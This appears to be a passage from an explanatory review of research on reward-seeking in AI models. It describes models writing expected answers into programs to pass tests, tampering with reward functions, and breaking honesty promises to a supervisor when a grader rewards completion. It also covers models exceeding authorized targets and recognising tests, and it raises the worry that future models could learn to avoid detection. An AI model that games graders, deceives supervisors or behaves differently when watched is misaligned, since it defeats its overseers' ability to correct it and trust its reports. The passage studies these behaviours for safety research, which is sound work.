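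Standard proofs that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the most reward don't refute this, since they typically require the agent to try every action in every state again and again, which no robot in a real house could do. The fact that training selects policies that earn a lot of reward doesn't refute it either. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people treat this as their main goal in life.

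On this view, a model that writes the expected answers into its program has found an unintended way to satisfy the tests, but this isn't evidence that it values reward itself. Better evidence would be a model that reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. Denison and colleagues' models rarely rewrote their reward function even though they could, and Metoyer's agents missed more than half the available reward, so neither behaved like a consistent reward-maximizer.

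This objection does not apply to agents that maximize predicted reward by construction, such as the standard planning agent in the gridworld with value cells and the agents that Ring and Orseau studied. For other agents, the theory describes the behaviour that training favours, and a more capable learner should come closer to that behaviour. If tampering earns more reward than honest work, each success reinforces it, even if the policy has no concept of reward. The small networks that learned to use a switch or a bucket in Opryshko and colleagues' gridworlds presumably had no such concept. The objection is also weaker for language models than for the robot, because they have been trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. They can therefore reason about how to get a high score early in training, and the reward can strengthen that reasoning. Those who make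 the objection have accepted this last point.

### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

A model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to do what its developer intended behave in the same way as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI. Their method has four steps:

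1. They write thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and the developer or users prefer the opposite.
2. They train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on a set with the preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and record how often each behaves in a certain way.
4. They compare the two rates. If behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference in both copies, the model is siding with the grader.

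The documents need two opposing preferences because a model that learns only what the grader likes may conclude that users like it too. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

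They then tested intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model promises a supervisor to be honest but can complete the task only by breaking the promise:

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completing the task | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
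| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Preferences about programming style showed a similar trend. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, developers and fictional EU laws, while the way it weighed the other parties against each other changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to a version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

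Højmark and colleagues expect more training to strengthen this tendency, because the same strategy of working out what the grader will reward succeeds in many environments. The tendency is also hard to train away, since a model that predicts the grader correctly gets as much reward as one with the intended goal. Their results are the strongest evidence so far that training favours the pursuit of reward as models improve. They change a model's beliefs and observe the effect on its behaviour, so they don't have to interpret what it writes about its reasons.

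It doesn't settle the dispute, though. Their definition of reward-seeking includes a model that pleases its grader to serve some other goal, such as avoiding further changes to itself. The results cover only certain programming tasks and versions of o3 without safety training. They also show that a model does what it thinks the grader rewards, and an agent might do that without ever trying to interfere with the grader.

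### When the model recognizes the test

All these tests assume that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Højmark and colleagues used training documents to convey what the grader would reward instead of telling the model directly, partly because models may recognize a direct statement as a test. In one of their examples, a model chose to follow the users' preference because it predicted that graders would reward this.

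In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which investigators examined the model's internal activity for signs that it thought it was being tested. They linked such signs to a specific choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic said little about how the awareness changed those choices, so readers can't tell how much to adjust the other results.

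OpenAI has reported improvement in tests of whether models go beyond an authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and the later GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse misbehaviour. METR could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less often in tests, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.
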